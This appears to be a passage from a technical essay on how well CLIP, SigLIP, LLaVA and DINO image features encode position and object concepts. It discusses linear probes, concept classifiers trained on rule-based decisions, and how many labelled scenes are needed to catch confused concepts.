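*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) makes a similar case for position. In its test, a model had to match two photographs to their captions when the photographs differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP matched 1.9% of the pairs correctly, while LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes the output of the same frozen CLIP encoder as input, matched 93.2%. LLaVA-1.5 also scored 49.6% on the caption test of Tong and colleagues, compared with 20.7% for CLIP.

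Much of the information about left and right is in the vectors for individual image patches. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on only the vector that summarises the whole image, it succeeded on 8.7% of the left-right pairs, compared with 68.9% for a similar version with all the patch vectors. A developer whose rules mention "left lane" should therefore give the concept classifier the patch vectors.

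But a linear probe recovers information because it trains on the correct answers. Koishigarina and colleagues knew the colour of every object in their rendered scenes and trained the probes on these colours. A neuro-symbolic predictor that needs a remedy for reasoning shortcuts has no such labels. Its concept classifier can have the same form as the probe and use the same features, but it trains on decisions.

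In the 100 scenes, the merged detectors get 20 of the 200 concept values wrong, so training a probe on concept labels would push it to separate pedestrians from red lights. The same detectors get every decision right, so training on decisions gives no signal to separate them. A high probe score therefore shows that the intended concepts are available in the features, but it doesn't show that training under the rules will find them.

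A few labels may be enough if they include scenes with only one of the two objects, since only those 20 scenes show that the detectors are wrong. If a developer labels ten scenes at random from a large set with the same proportions, there is an 11% chance of missing this type entirely. Labeling 20 scenes reduces the chance to about 1%. Choosing scenes that contain only one of two confusable concepts would avoid the problem.

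Koishigarina and colleagues also offer a repair that needs no concept labels for the task. They trained one linear map on CLIP's text vectors, using captions with swapped adjectives and nouns as negatives. On CLEVR, the map raised accuracy at choosing the right caption from 58% to 95%, but the training captions there stated each object's true colour, which amounts to concept supervision.

A map trained on COCO, a general collection of captioned photographs, doesn't have this problem, but its gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes in real photographs, and from 62% to 74% on one with swapped words. Developers could use this map to improve the text vectors that initialise a concept classifier. They could also have a model like LLaVA label the concepts, but that is a separate remedy with its own label noise.

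Even a probe trained on labelled images can introduce errors. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared models by their accuracy on images that lack the usual visual cues for a class, relative to what their accuracy on images with those cues would predict. CLIP's advantage on this measure dropped significantly after researchers trained a linear classifier on its frozen features with ImageNet labels. A probe learns whatever predicts the labels, so if pedestrians and red lights usually occur together in the labelled photographs, the pedestrian probe may rely on both.

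### Newer backbones

Most of these numbers come from CLIP models released between 2021 and 2023, and later models avoid some of the errors. In the test by Tong and colleagues, SigLIP scored nearly twice as high on average as OpenAI's CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true members of a class from misleading images. It identified more than 220 failure cases of four types: ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the picture, and misleading visual cues. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers, but it handled ambiguous words and text in images much worse.

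That result seems to contradict the animal test, in which ImageNet classifiers did better than CLIP. The two studies used different images, and each relied partly on errors that researchers had already found in particular models, so a backbone's ranking depends on which models' errors the test includes.

Progress on position is less clear. Li and colleagues found that SigLIP matched only 1.9% of the left-right pairs correctly, the same as CLIP. Fine-tuning SigLIP on LLaVA's training data, with captions that swapped left and right as negatives, lowered its score to zero.

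The best recent evidence on SigLIP 2 is indirect. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks vision encoders by how well a language model performs with them, and versions of SigLIP 2 rank highest. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture, the leading combinations of encoder and language model scored between about 85% and 92%. The same SigLIP 2 encoder scored 84.7% with one language model and 91.8% with another, so the score depends heavily on the language model.

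Scores of this kind also can't rule out the confusions that matter for rules. The two merged detectors in the 100 invented scenes would score 90% on such questions. A test can expose this confusion only if enough of its pictures contain just one of the two objects.

Other researchers are trying to repair existing encoders. *GenHancer* (2025) uses a lightweight image-generating model to improve the visual detail in CLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP features, and reports better results than an earlier method of this type.

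The DINO models learn without captions, so they can't attach a colour word to the wrong object. They may still confuse things that appear in the same settings. Training on small crops could encourage this, because a crop showing a traffic light is good evidence of a crossing, where pedestrians are also common. None of the results above tests whether DINOv3 confuses traffic lights with pedestrians.

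Before training under the rules, a developer could check whether the pretrained features distinguish each pair of concepts that the rules treat alike. This would take a few dozen labelled pictures per pair, each containing only one of the two concepts, and a probe on the frozen features. A second probe after training would show whether fine-tuning had removed the distinction, and the concept classifier's outputs on the same pictures would show whether the classifier uses it.
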